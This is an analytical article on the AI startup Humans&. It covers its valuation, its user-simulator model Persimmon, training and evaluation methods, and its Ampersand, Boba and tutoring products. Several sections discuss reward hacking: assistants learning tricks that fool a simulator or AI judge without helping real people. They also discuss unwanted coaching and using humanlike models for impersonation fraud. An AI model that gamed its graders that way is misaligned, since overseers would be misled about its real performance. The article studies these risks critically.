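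Microsoft has given some support, presumably unintentionally, to the technical half of the company's thesis, though it gains nothing if Humans& succeeds. It writes that collaborative models need "social intelligence", meaning that they can follow turn-taking, resolve conflicting requests and adapt to a group's norms. It calls this a frontier in training and evaluation, and says it is investing in data and model designs for it. That investment is also bad news for Humans&, because a rival with far more customers is working on the same problem.

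The thesis could therefore be right even if the company fails. Roko's Basilisk suggests that failure would reveal how hard it is to teach machines to collaborate, but Humans& could also fail just because Slack copied its best features. And even a popular product wouldn't settle whether it augments workers or replaces them.

### Price

From February on, critics wrote mostly about the price and hardly at all about workers. The worry had begun in January, when Garfinkle (2026) wrote in Fortune that she had "grown completely numb to AI funding numbers" (*$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare*, 30 January). She cited a calculation by Crunchbase, a business data company, that over 40% of seed and Series A funding so far that year had gone into rounds of $100 million or more. (Series A is usually the round after seed.) Her examples were Humans&, Ricursive Intelligence (an AI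 lab that raised $300 million) and Merge Labs (Altman's brain-computer interface company, which raised $252 million).

The headline presents this as 40% of *rounds* rather than of the money raised. If 100 startups raised $5 million each and one raised $480 million, the large round would account for 49% of the money but only 1% of the rounds. Most founders were still raising ordinary sums. The figure also covers barely a month, so a few deals could change it a lot.

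Later data suggest that January was not unusual. In late February, Intelligibberish's *AI Startups Are Worth Billions Before They Build Anything* (2026), which names Humans& as its first example, put the share at over half, though it is a small site repeating someone else's number. Walker (2026) has better evidence in *AI Is the Clear Outlier at the Seed Stage Right Now*. He compared 1,346 American seed rounds from the previous 12 months and found that AI companies had a far higher median round size and median valuation than any other sector. The typical AI startup was therefore expensive too, since a few giant companies can barely move a median.

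Garfinkle feared that only a crash could still shock her. By September there was little sign of one at this end of the market. Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* on negotiations for a larger seed round than that of Humans&.

Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who first led the Allen Institute for AI, made the fullest case against such prices in the first half of 2026. In *The Virgin Unicorns*, he lists 12 labs, including Humans&, with a combined valuation of about $127 billion and nothing on general sale. He complains that investors are "pricing CVs, not products". Nvidia has a stake in nine of the 12. It also sells chips to AI labs, so some of what it invests may come back as orders. It can therefore be less fussy about price than an investor who has only the shares.

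He then works out how much a surviving lab would have to be worth for the investors to do well. Early investors aim for ten times their money, and most of the 12 labs will probably end up worth nothing. If only one survives, it has to be worth ten times $127 billion, or about $1.3 trillion. This is a little unfair, because investors want ten times from a winner but are usually content with about three times from a whole portfolio. On that basis the survivor would still need to be worth about $380 billion.

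Etzioni sees biotechnology as the closest parallel, because companies there also spend years on research before they have anything to sell. A study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016 found that they created over $100 billion in shareholder value even though more than half failed. Backing unproven science can therefore be profitable, but biotech investors usually provide money in stages, as results come in, while these labs get it in one large round. The counterexample is OpenAI, which had no consumer product for seven years and then, by his account, went from no revenue to over $10 billion in three years.

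The investors' defence is weak. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* cites more than 40 neolabs that raised $40 billion as proof that ambition on this scale is no longer limited to a few giant companies. But Radical itself backs neolabs, and investors' willingness to pay these prices doesn't show that the prices were sensible.

A higher valuation in Humans&'s next round would not answer the sceptics. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) presents a report by the venture firm Leonis Capital, which counts $94.3 billion invested in 119 neolabs since 2024, most of them without revenue. Leonis found that their pricing often resembles an auction for researchers, and that strong demand for one round can itself become the argument for a higher price in the next, a cycle that only paying customers would break.

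Published valuations can also mislead. 虎嗅网's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese version of a Forbes article, reports that the British lab Ineffable Intelligence sold its seed round in two parts. The first part valued the company at about $55 million before the new money, and the second, roughly a month later, valued it at $4 billion. The public heard the higher figure. Staff who joined afterwards got share options priced close to it, so they took more risk for less gain. The article is not about Humans&, but Scale had invested in that company months before its launch, presumably for less than the January price.

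Humans& could be worth a tenth of what its investors paid and still be right that collaborative training helps workers. But the price does matter to its promise to augment workers rather than replace them, because investors who pay a lot expect a lot back. One of Etzioni's cautionary tales is Inflection AI, which raised $1.5 billion on its founders' reputations before Microsoft hired most of the team in 2024. If something similar happened to Humans&, its staff would easily find new jobs, but the promise would lapse.

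Success would also put pressure on Humans& to replace workers. To return ten times the January price, the company would have to be worth about $45 billion. If the market valued it at ten times its annual revenue, it would need $4.5 billion a year, or about 12.5 million users paying $30 a month. If it instead charged employers $10,000 a year for every job its software allowed them to cut, it would need only 450,000 of those jobs, and an employer that saved a $70,000 salary on each one would think the software cheap.

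## Persimmon: a model trained to behave like people

In September 2026, Humans& released its first model, Persimmon. It plays the people in a group chat, including people who are late, vague or not very helpful, instead of trying to be a good assistant. The newsletter Model Context Experience, reprinted on the jobs site Simplify, describes one of the company's scenarios. Three students must give a joint presentation in four days. Two have written their parts, but the third skipped a planning call and has produced only an outline. Their grade depends partly on what they say about one another's contributions, and they are using the chat to work out what to do.

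A typical chatbot playing the third student would probably apologise, explain itself and propose a timetable. Persimmon is supposed to behave like a real student, who might blame a busy week and promise to do it tonight.

### Practice partners

Humans& plans to have its assistant practise on simulated people, which explains why it began with Persimmon, a seemingly odd first step for a company that wants AI to help people at work. In a press release from 1 September, also on Simplify, the company describes reinforcement learning that "simulates long-horizon human and AI interaction".

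Real colleagues would make better partners, but a million hour-long conversations at $20 an hour would cost $20 million. A two-month project would also take two months every time the assistant tried it.

An assistant in training might need to have the same awkward conversation with an adjuster eight times, but a human adjuster would also remember the earlier attempts and know what was coming by the third. A simulated adjuster can start afresh each time, and nobody loses a customer when the assistant behaves badly in the early rounds.

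The drawback is that the assistant learns whatever works on the simulated people, so they have to be unhelpful in the same ways real people are. If the simulated homeowner in the flood example always says in the first message that a pipe burst, the assistant earns no extra reward for asking about the cause and won't learn to ask.

The best argument for training a model specifically to play the user is that the cheaper approach, telling an ordinary chatbot to do it, produces unrealistic users. According to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, users simulated this way resemble the models that play them, which makes them cooperative and much alike. Agents that look strong against them often fail with real people, some of whom are impatient, unclear or reluctant to share information.

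Simulation is cheaper than paying people, but it still takes a lot of hardware. According to the press release, DeepInfra, a cloud company, would supply Humans& with more than a thousand of Nvidia's B300 chips. Harik was a lead investor in DeepInfra's Series B, so he has an interest on both sides of the deal. In November, Humans& also released software to ease a bottleneck in this kind of training. Some chips generate conversations while others update the model, and the first group must regularly receive the new version. In the company's benchmark with the 445 GB model GLM-5.3, the software sent only the changes, about 0.6% of the full size, and interrupted the conversations for 0.22 seconds instead of six.

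### How to train a user model

Humans& has not published every step of Persimmon's training, but open research covers the main options.

The simplest is imitation. The developer collects real conversations, hides one person's next message, and trains the model to give that message a high probability. If the message consists of the words w₁ to wₙ, training maximises

Σ log p(wₜ | the conversation so far, w₁ … wₜ₋₁).

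This formula doesn't account for the many other messages a person could have sent. Suppose a manager asks an adjuster to visit a house on Thursday, and the adjuster writes "can't thurs, fri?" If a model writes "Thursday's no good, how about Friday", it gets no credit, even though the meaning is the same. Rewarding similarity instead can reward the wrong meaning, because "can thurs, fri?" differs from the real message by only two characters but means something else.

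*HumanLM* (2026), from a group at Stanford, presents a model that tries to describe the state of mind behind a user's message as well as produce a reply. A copy of the model's documentation at FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, lists six parts of this state: beliefs, goals, values, stance on the topic, emotion and communication style. For each part, the model makes several guesses, and an AI judge compares them and scores how well they fit the real person.

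The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then rewards each guess according to how it did against the others. With scores r₁ to rₖ, guess i gets

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose four guesses about a user's stance score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the best guess gets a normalized score of +1.67 and the worst gets −1. Training makes the best guess more likely and the worst less likely. Only relative quality matters, which is useful when a judge is better at ranking guesses than at scoring them consistently.

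The downloadable version on Hugging Face's *HumanLM-Opinion* page was trained on Reddit comments. FriendliAI says the data contains 46,000 responses by 4,600 users, or about ten each. That is enough to pick up someone's views on a few subjects. But people arguing with strangers on Reddit behave differently from colleagues who have to keep working together, so a lab that wants to simulate an office needs other data.

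*Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh et al., 2024) introduces DITTO, a training method for which fewer than ten samples of a person's work, such as emails, may be enough to teach a model to write like them. DITTO treats each sample as better than anything the model produces and trains the model on those comparisons. It then repeats the process with the improved model's attempts. DITTO was designed to let people show a model what they want rather than describe it, but an assistant that writes like its user is also a model of that user.

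A user model also needs a description of the person it is simulating. In the Stanford group's data, each user has a profile, or *persona*, with sections on demographics, interests, values, communication and statistics. In practice, much of this information is missing because people keep it private or have only just joined. Stanford's *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators* addresses this problem. "Dropout" means randomly leaving out parts of the input during training so that the model learns to work without them. A workplace simulator would often need this ability, since a new client has hardly any history.

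According to a summary on the site OpenTrain, Turing-RL rewards a model for writing messages that an AI judge finds hard to distinguish from human ones, rather than for matching the one real reply. Both of the adjuster's possible refusals could then score well. But this also rewards the model for exploiting the judge's blind spots, and a message can look entirely human without being something this particular person would say.

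### The Trickle Test

According to the newsletter on Simplify, Humans& uses the Trickle Test to check whether Persimmon reveals information at a human pace. The test starts with a real conversation and a list of facts that one participant knew. The model gets the facts and plays that participant, turn by turn. After each turn, the test compares what the model has revealed with what the person had revealed by then.

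Take a homeowner who knows four relevant facts about a flood. Over four turns, the real homeowner had revealed one, one, two and finally four of them. A helpful chatbot gives all four at once, so it is ahead by three, three, two and zero facts, an average of two. A perfect imitation would average zero. (This is one natural way to score the test, and the numbers are invented.)

The test is important to the company's thesis because an assistant can learn to ask about the burst pipe only by talking with people who have not mentioned it.

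One weakness is that another homeowner might have mentioned the river immediately, so a model that does so isn't necessarily unrealistic. A fairer standard would be the range of paces across many people, but measuring that would require many conversations about similar floods.

### What the Turing test scores mean

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a three-party version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. A human judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. A judge who can't tell them apart can only guess and will pick the AI as the person half the time, so the target for the AI is 50%.

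Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73% of the time after the researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona. That was enough to show it could pass, which was what the researchers were testing. For a simulator, however, 73% is worse than 50%, because it means the judges detected a real difference between the model and the person, even though they drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the humans, perhaps because it fitted the judges' idea of how people chat. An assistant that practised on it would be practising on an exaggerated version of human behaviour.

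The company's Multi-User Turing Test uses its own AI judge, which sees eight turns of conversation and has to tell the model from a person. Humans& now has two further models, Pro and Ultra, and in November 2026 it reported scores of 18% for Persimmon and 48% for Ultra. The judge therefore correctly identified Persimmon about 82% of the time and Ultra 52% of the time, which is little better than guessing. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error would be about five points, so Ultra's 48% would be compatible with a perfect score of 50%.

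Persimmon's low score shows that the judge can detect something, because a judge that couldn't would give every model 50%. Ultra must therefore have lost whatever usually gave Persimmon away. But the judge may rely on a few habits, such as tidy punctuation or overlong messages, and Ultra could have dropped those and still seem strange to people. That risk is greater if the company trained Ultra against this judge or a similar one, as Turing-RL would. Human judges who know the kind of group involved would be a much better check.

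These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4.5's 73%, because Jones and Bergen's judges were human, had five minutes, and could ask whatever they liked. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* also reports that performance dropped sharply without the persona in the prompt. Persimmon is probably no worse a mimic than a chatbot from early 2025, and Ultra has not overtaken people.

Eight turns is also very short. In a chat among four people, it may be only two messages each, so there is little chance to forget a promise or contradict oneself. Longer conversations give the judge more clues. If the judge is right 52% of the time after eight turns and the rest of the conversation is equally revealing, the strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the length, and the judge would be right about 69% of the time after 800 turns. Humans& wants to train for work that goes on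 for weeks or months, so the longer test is more relevant.

The test material is also less "multi-user" than the name implies. One of the three datasets is TutorMoments, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) built from one-on-one maths tutoring sessions. Teachers marked the points where the tutor had to choose between helping the student and letting them keep struggling. When Ai2 uses the dataset, one language model takes over as tutor from such a point and another plays the student. User models are built for that second role, so the dataset is a sensible choice, but it doesn't test how a model handles a quarrel among four colleagues.

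### The dispute over the User Sim Index

In an October 2026 dispute over the User Sim Index, which scores how closely simulated users resemble real ones, Zelikman argued about which measures should count. He has a stake in the answer because he runs a company with a simulator to promote. The question still matters, because changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two models.

Suppose 70% of real users answer an assistant's clarifying question and 30% ignore it. One simulator always answers, while the other answers at random 70% of the time.

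| Measure | Always answers | Answers 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts what a given user did | 70% | 58% |
| Share of questions ignored (real users: 30%) | 0% | 30% |

The second simulator's 58% comes from 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3. It has the right mixture of users but can't predict which type each user is, so it scores lower on the first measure. But it is much better for training an assistant. An assistant trained with the first simulator would never encounter users who ignore questions, and might ask ten in a row.

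A company that wants to predict how a particular client will react has good reason to prefer the first measure. For training an assistant, the mixture matters more. It would be most informative to train two assistants in the same way against different simulators and see which does better with real people. That is slow and costs money, but it would also show whether a high score on either the index or the Turing test is worth having.

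### Too uniform and too agreeable

The table also shows why uniformity is a persistent problem. A model rewarded for predicting single replies scores highest by always giving the most common one.

In Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, AI-generated respondents pointed to the same conclusion as a survey of 604 people, but gave far fewer distinct answers. This matters for training an assistant, because the unusual answers are the most important ones to include. A simulator could get the average right and still leave out every customer who panics, lies or disappears for a week. The omission may not matter much to a company that only wants to know which of two designs customers prefer.

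Imitating particular people is harder still. Researchers call a model of one individual a *digital twin*. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared such twins with the people they represented in preregistered tests and identified five systematic distortions. The information given to the twins ranged from a full profile to nothing. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on a study that found twins do not yet reproduce the views of their originals.

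This is a problem for anyone who wants to rehearse a meeting with a simulation of their own boss. It matters less for Humans&, because an assistant can learn from simulated colleagues who are realistic but not modeled on specific people.

Agreeableness could do more damage to the company's pitch. An adjuster who enjoys pricing repairs might object when an assistant starts doing it. If the simulated adjuster gratefully accepts every draft, the assistant never encounters that objection, and training will favour taking over the task. The assistant would then automate more than real workers want, even though its training appeared to consult workers at every step.

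Persimmon's designers clearly know about this, because they set out to build a model that isn't always helpful. But the Trickle Test measures only how gradually the model reveals facts, so a simulated adjuster could do that at a human pace and still agree to everything.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* suggests a remedy in which a program generates instructions for many kinds of user, and the method keeps those that seem human and together cover more of what real people do. This rewards variety directly. The approach could also work with a model such as Ultra, although somebody would still have to collect enough real behaviour to know what is missing.

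### Impersonation and replacement

A model that can pass for a colleague during training can also pass for one in a fraud. Someone who got into a company's chat could have the model pose as an employee, join conversations for a few days and then ask for a password. Human pacing would make the impersonation more convincing, since people are more likely to suspect a stranger who explains everything in one neat paragraph. A method like DITTO adds to the problem because it needs no more than ten examples of a person's writing to imitate their style, and a stolen mailbox contains far more.

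It is less clear how much worse Persimmon makes things. With the right prompt, GPT-4.5 could already pass as human for five minutes, and criminals did not have to wait for a specialised model. A good user model adds the ability to keep passing as human in a group.

Safety filters can stop only some of this. A filter can refuse a request to imitate a named person or block a message that asks for a password. But when a fraud is spread over many messages, most of them are harmless on their own, and "can't thurs, fri?" looks the same whether a researcher or a criminal asked for it. Automatic detection is also difficult, since Ultra's score of 48% means that an AI judge trying to spot the machine could hardly do so. Such detectors will become less reliable as Humans& gets closer to its target. A hidden statistical watermark in the text would help more if the company controls where the model runs,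 but short chat messages leave little room for one.

The other worry is that a good enough copy of a worker could replace the worker. Biddulph (2026), in *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, considers a model that could faithfully simulate any person doing any mental task. It would be faster and cheaper than the person, and many copies could run at once. Biddulph thinks it might be considerably safer than the AI systems that labs are otherwise likely to build, because its goals would match the person's. But he warns that powerful simulators could be "very harmful and destabilizing", and calls for a public discussion of how to use them.

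Persimmon is a long way from this. It imitates how people talk about their work, which is different from doing it. Some of the traits that make it realistic, such as simulating a student who hasn't finished the slides, also make it a poor substitute for a worker.

Those traits are an advantage in jobs that involve being the other person in a conversation. Companies pay people to answer surveys, try out new products and play difficult customers in staff training. A simulator could take over part of that work, which would be automation in the ordinary sense. Most of what Persimmon does in training replaces nobody, since no company would have hired people for millions of practice conversations. But a market research firm that could get 600 plausible respondents from Ultra might well stop paying 600 real ones, even if the answers were a little more alike.

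## Ampersand, Boba and Ampersand Tutor: the pitch as a product

Humans& built its simulated people so that an assistant, Ampersand, could practise on them. It released Ampersand v0.1 on 20 October 2026. Boba, an assistant for personal and group chats, followed two days later, and Ampersand Tutor, a model for teaching, came out late in the month. Nine months after the company's launch, its pitch could now be compared with released products.

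### A coding model as the starting point

Humans& built Ampersand from GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face. Starting from an existing model saved Humans& the expensive first stage of training, so it only had to do the post-training.

Z.ai had already post-trained GLM-5.3 with other priorities before Humans& trained it to involve people. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) describes the model as an update focused on coding, long-horizon tasks and cybersecurity. Those are close to the abilities that Peng objected to at Anthropic.

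This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since an assistant that can't do anything by itself would be a poor colleague. But further training usually changes a model's habits more than its abilities, so Ampersand can probably still do a lot of work alone if a customer wants it to.

Z.ai planned to release the weights two weeks after the launch in mid-August, which would have left Humans& about seven weeks to retrain the model. Unless it had early access, the company must have had most of its method ready and applied it to a new open model as soon as it could. This helps Humans& because it can switch to a better starting model when one appears, but a competitor that worked out the method could do the same just as quickly.

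### The training loop

The training repeats four steps:

1. Humans& sets up a simulation with many simulated people, who have goals of their own.
2. The model joins them as an assistant for a long stretch of simulated time.
3. The model earns a reward that depends on whether the people reach their goals.
4. The training software updates the model to favour what it did in high-scoring runs.

In ordinary training, a model is typically rewarded for a good answer, but here the reward depends on whether the people meet their deadline. The model earns nothing for an excellent answer if they are still late, and it can earn the full reward while saying very little.

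Suppose a manager, an adjuster and a trainee at an insurer share a chat with the assistant, and the manager asks whether they can settle a flood claim today. The policy covers burst pipes but not rivers. Only the adjuster knows where the water came from, and hasn't thought to mention it. The manager wants a correct decision by the evening, the adjuster wants never to reopen the file, and the trainee wants to learn to decide such claims alone. The assistant earns one point for each person who gets their wish. (These numbers are invented too.)

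| What the assistant does | Chance that it works | People who reach their goal if it does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a burst pipe and answers at once | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Asks the adjuster about the cause, then answers | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Asks about the cause, then stays silent while the trainee decides | 72% | 3 | 2.16 |

Asking is better than guessing because the adjuster replies in time 90% of the time, while the guess is right only 60% of the time. Staying silent after asking is better still. The trainee gets the decision right 80% of the time, so the chance that everything works is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, but when it does, all three people are happy. Staying silent from the start would not have helped, because nobody would have raised the cause.

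A grader that looked only at the first reply would probably rate the immediate answer higher, since it is complete and confident. If the assistant stayed silent, the grader would have nothing to score.

Even with the new reward, the assistant would score higher by giving the answer than by staying silent if the trainee were right less than two-thirds of the time. A model trained this way could therefore learn when to stay silent.

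### Whose goals count

The example depends heavily on the trainee's wish to learn. If the trainee only wanted to go home, the last row would be worth 0.72 × 2, or 1.44, and the assistant would do better to make the decision, even though the claim and the assistant's abilities would be the same.

So a reward for reaching people's goals favours augmentation only if the simulated people want to do the work, get better at it or keep it, and someone at Humans& has to give them those wishes. The company could also simulate a director who wants fewer adjusters to settle the same number of claims, and the reward would count that goal like any other. The choice of which goals to simulate matters more than the slogan because it determines what the model learns to protect.

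Real offices also don't weigh everyone's goals equally. The director can overrule the trainee and also buys the software.

Waiting for the final result also makes it harder to tell which choice is better. In the small example, Humans& would need about 15 runs of each to be fairly confident that asking is better than answering at once. A long simulation contains hundreds of other messages, and any of them could affect who reaches which goal. If they add random variation with a standard deviation of five points to the total, detecting the same advantage takes about 570 runs of each, which is more than anyone could do with real insurers.

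### What Humans& reported

Humans& tested assistants with simulated users, who got more done with Ampersand than with Anthropic's Claude Fable or the other models. But Ampersand scored below Fable on a separate test called Teamwork, and the company says the model also coached people who did not want coaching. Humans& deserves some credit for reporting these two weaknesses.

The main result shows that Ampersand is good at helping simulated users reach simulated goals. That is sensible for a developer to check, but it can't show that anyone's job is safer or more valuable, because simulated users have no wages, no skills to keep up and no employer who might cut a job once three people can do the work of four.

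It is also unclear how much it shows about helping real people, because reinforcement learning pushes a model to exploit any unrealistic feature of a simulated user, as Lin and Tomlin (2025) explain in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*. If an odd phrase makes the simulated user more cooperative than a person would be, a model with enough training will find that phrase and use it.

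Whether the simulator that trained Ampersand also graded it therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that people reach their goals 50% of the time with the starting model and 65% with Fable. Training then teaches Ampersand to ask better questions, which adds ten points with anybody, and a trick that adds 20 points but works only on the simulator. The results would look like this:

| Assistant | Same simulator as in training | Real people |
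|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% |
| Fable | 65% | 65% |
| Ampersand | 80% | 60% |

Ampersand wins easily on the simulator but loses with real people. Two-thirds of the improvement came from a trick that possibly no one at the company noticed. Fable would have had no chance to learn it, because it had never practised on these simulated people.

We would expect a lower Teamwork score if this had happened. A more innocent explanation is that Fable is a stronger model than GLM-5.3 and has an advantage in any test that Humans& did not train for. GLM-5.3's own Teamwork score would help decide between the two explanations. If Ampersand did clearly better than GLM-5.3, it would have learned something that carries over to other settings, even if it still scored below Fable.

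Training on one simulator and testing on another would reduce the problem, though not by much if the company built both from the same conversations. It also helps to separate the scoring. Lin and Tomlin point out that the model that plays the user doesn't have to be the one that decides whether the task succeeded. A program can check whether a group agreed on a date. But if the goal is for everyone to feel that the decision was fair, another model probably has to judge, and it may share the simulator's blind spots.

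### When a simulated user is satisfied

Even an honest grader has to decide when a person has reached a goal, and simulated people may be too easy to satisfy. In Lin and Tomlin's example, a model playing someone who wants to buy a first espresso machine accepts almost any reasonable suggestion. A real buyer thinks about the weekly cleaning, asks for alternatives and compares prices, so an assistant that has practised only on the simulated buyer has no reason to find out what the person cares about.

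Workers will probably be harder to satisfy than shoppers. An adjuster might want both to settle the claim and to make the homeowner feel well treated, or might enjoy the part of the job that the assistant offers to take over. Few people would list all this if asked for their goals at the start of the week.

A language model playing the user can also remember a long conversation almost perfectly, so the assistant isn't penalized for sending it ten paragraphs, whereas a person would stop reading. Lin and Tomlin argue that training with such users does little to teach a model to communicate efficiently. Long messages are a particular problem in group chats.

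Persimmon's designers were right to set out to fix one fault on this list, the excessive helpfulness. In cooperative games, models that practised with partners that weren't trained to be humanlike learned narrow habits that failed with people. Lin and Tomlin also think that a simulator may only need to match people in the behaviour that matters for a particular task. For a group chat, that would surely include how long a message can be before people stop reading.

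Checking the results against human judgement would be cheaper than an office trial. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, also used simulated conversations (48,540 of them) and an AI judge, but had experts review some of the judge's decisions. In 83.3% of the reviewed cases, most of the experts agreed with the judge, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Ampersand's reported results include no such check. It would show whether people agree that the simulated users got what they wanted, though it would not make those users more realistic.

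### Unwanted coaching

A reward for people's success could easily produce the coaching habit. Suppose the assistant sends 20 people a reminder that nobody asked for, and it helps one of them finish on time but irritates the other 19. The reward still goes up, because being left in peace wasn't one of the goals.

A real group would mute an assistant that nagged, and then it couldn't help even the one person who needed it. Humans& could train the model to avoid this by letting simulated people mute it or leave the chat, so that nagging reduces its later rewards. Long simulations suit this well, since irritation takes time to build up.

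Office workers may not be able to mute the assistant. If their employer installed it, a reminder to finish a report may feel like an order, and they might reasonably wonder who else can see that they needed one. Such an assistant would take over a bit of the manager's job and could make the adjuster's worse. It would still fit "augment, don't replace", because the adjuster keeps the job and the slogan doesn't cover whether people like the work that is left.

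### Boba

Boba is recognisably the assistant the founders described in January, but it works in personal and group chats rather than in the office. Colleagues could presumably use it too.

It has plenty of competition. Chorus' *The personal assistant* advertises an assistant that joins a group chat, checks everyone's calendars, books the flights and follows up afterwards. It works in iMessage, WhatsApp, Slack and Microsoft Teams, so it can already reach people at work. Chorus even treats unrequested coaching as a selling point, promising a recap "you did not ask for and definitely needed" and describing the assistant's manner as ranging from "gentle to menace". The only difference between this feature and a fault listed in a model card may be that people who sign up for Chorus know what they are getting.

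The assistant in Pally's *Group chat concierge* (2026), by contrast, speaks only when someone tags it, when it is replying in one of its own threads, or when a scheduled post is due. Anyone in the group can ask it to pause the schedule or stop. This rule is cruder than learning when to keep quiet, but it is predictable, and people can understand it in a few seconds.

Pally's rule would fail in the flood chat. Nobody would tag the assistant to ask what caused the damage, because the manager doesn't know that the cause matters and the adjuster hasn't thought of it. An assistant with Ampersand's training might notice that the cause is missing and ask. In a chat about a ski trip, it might notice that two friends have booked different weekends. Whether this is worth the occasional unwelcome interruption depends on how often the assistant is right. A group could find out by using each kind of assistant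 for a month.

An assistant that takes part in both personal and group chats also has to keep secrets. Suppose one of the friends tells it privately that the trip is too expensive. The group would reach a workable plan sooner if everyone knew, so a reward for reaching goals would encourage the assistant to tell them, unless keeping the matter private is itself one of the friend's goals. Pally handles this with another fixed rule, which keeps anything personal from a user's accounts out of the group unless that user shares it. A rule is probably the better choice because a single mistake could end a friendship.

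These products are also in some tension with the "deeper connective tissue" that Humans& talked about in January. Pally's *Find the assistant that fits the job* offers advice on keeping up with group chats "without reading every message", which would be a relief to many people. But if all four friends leave the reading to an assistant, they will have less to do with each other, even though they will still coordinate well.

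Boba is unlikely to replace many workers, because the friend who usually organises the trip does it unpaid and might be glad to stop. A few people do pay for this kind of help, and Pally is addressing them when it invites users to hand over "anything you'd hand a great assistant". The software could replace the person they pay, but for most users it just takes over a chore. That may be useful, but it doesn't test the promise to augment workers rather than replace them.

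### Ampersand Tutor

Tutoring suits the company's idea better. A tutor who does the exercise for the student has failed, however good the answer is, so helping too much is a mistake even from the customer's point of view. Teachers use *scaffolding* to mean help that lets students do something they couldn't do alone. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes it as a balancing act. A tutor who holds back may lead the student to struggle productively, but may also frustrate them into looking for a way round the problem.

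Current models aren't good at this. Ai2 found that models told only to tutor well gave too much support and rarely pushed students to think harder. The ten models that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested had a similar problem. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 16.3% of evaluations. A model that held back at the right times would therefore be an improvement.

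TutorMoments, which also supplied some of the conversations in the company's Multi-User Turing Test, measures this skill. Its 462 transcripts come from maths sessions with American students in grades 2 to 7, roughly ages seven to thirteen. Experienced teachers marked more than 1,500 moments and decided whether each called for scaffolding or for *rigor*, meaning a push to do harder thinking. Where they disagreed, the majority view counted.

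The model being tested teaches a simulated student for five turns, starting from one of these moments. An AI judge then classifies what the model did and compares that with what the teachers thought the moment needed. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of moments the model handled appropriately.

In one of Ai2's examples, a human tutor asked what 4/4 means and the student answered "four fourths", which is true but not very informative. The tutor then explained that a number over itself equals one. A model that took over at that point talked about a pizza in four pieces, which the judge classified as scaffolding. Another tutor might have asked the student to draw it. Whether the pizza was a good idea depends on how much the student had already understood, which is hard to judge from five turns of text.

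Humans& gave these scores for its tutor:

| Instructions to the model | Ampersand Tutor | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.754 | 0.500 (the model it started from) |
| Prompt that describes what the test measures | 0.919 | 0.926 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) |

With the plain prompt, the training cut errors from half of the moments to about a quarter, far too large a difference to be luck. With the more detailed prompt, the two models are level. Ai2's annotations contain 260 moments that called for rigor, so an even split between the two kinds gives at most 520 moments, and a gap of 0.007 is fewer than four of them.

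The second row is a problem for the company's view, reported in the Roko's Basilisk newsletter, that a model trained to work with people is fundamentally different from a general one with added features. A general model needed only a better prompt to match the specialist. A firm that sells tutoring software has to write that prompt only once, and the students never see it.

The special training still has some value, because a student who opens an ordinary chat window won't type instructions about scaffolding, and a model trained to scaffold doesn't need them. The training may also hold up better in a long session than a prompt, which a model can stop following, but five turns are too few to show that. It would also help to know the starting model's score with the detailed prompt. If that score was also about 0.9, the training did little more than remove the need for the prompt.

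### An AI student and an AI judge

In these tests, a model played the student and a model judged the tutor. As Ai2 acknowledges, the scores therefore measure how a tutor behaves, not whether anyone learned fractions.

The simulated student will probably learn too quickly. When Lin and Tomlin asked a model to play a beginner in linear algebra, it immediately understood any explanation and might even correct the teacher or go on to a graduate-level proof. Pushing a student like that to think harder nearly always goes well, but a real ten-year-old may say "I get it" just to make the questions stop.

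The judge is also less reliable on rigor than on scaffolding. *TutorMoments* comes with a warning to that effect, and *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the problem. Three researchers with experience of maths tutoring labelled 204 turns from a different set of dialogues, and GPT-5.4 labelled the same turns. The paper compares them by the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that the judge finds (R) with the share of its findings that are correct (P):

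F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

As the judge, GPT-5.4 scored 0.833 for scaffolding and 0.674 for rigor. If precision and recall for rigor were equal, it would miss about a third of the real pushes for rigor, and about a third of those it reported would be wrong. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other about rigor, so part of the difficulty is that what counts as a push is unclear even to people.

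This was a different judge on different data, so its error rates don't apply directly to Ampersand Tutor. But a score above 0.9 from a judge that makes many mistakes on half of the material may mean that the tutor is doing things the judge can easily recognise. Ai2 noticed that when models push for rigor, they use fewer strategies than human tutors and often just ask students to explain their answers. A tutor that ended every message with "how do you know?" could score very well on the test and still frustrate a child.

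Humans& also had time to prepare. Ai2 released the transcripts and code on 7 August, more than two months before Ampersand Tutor came out. They could have influenced the company's choices even if it didn't train on them, since any team that checks its versions against a public test tends to keep the ones that do well.

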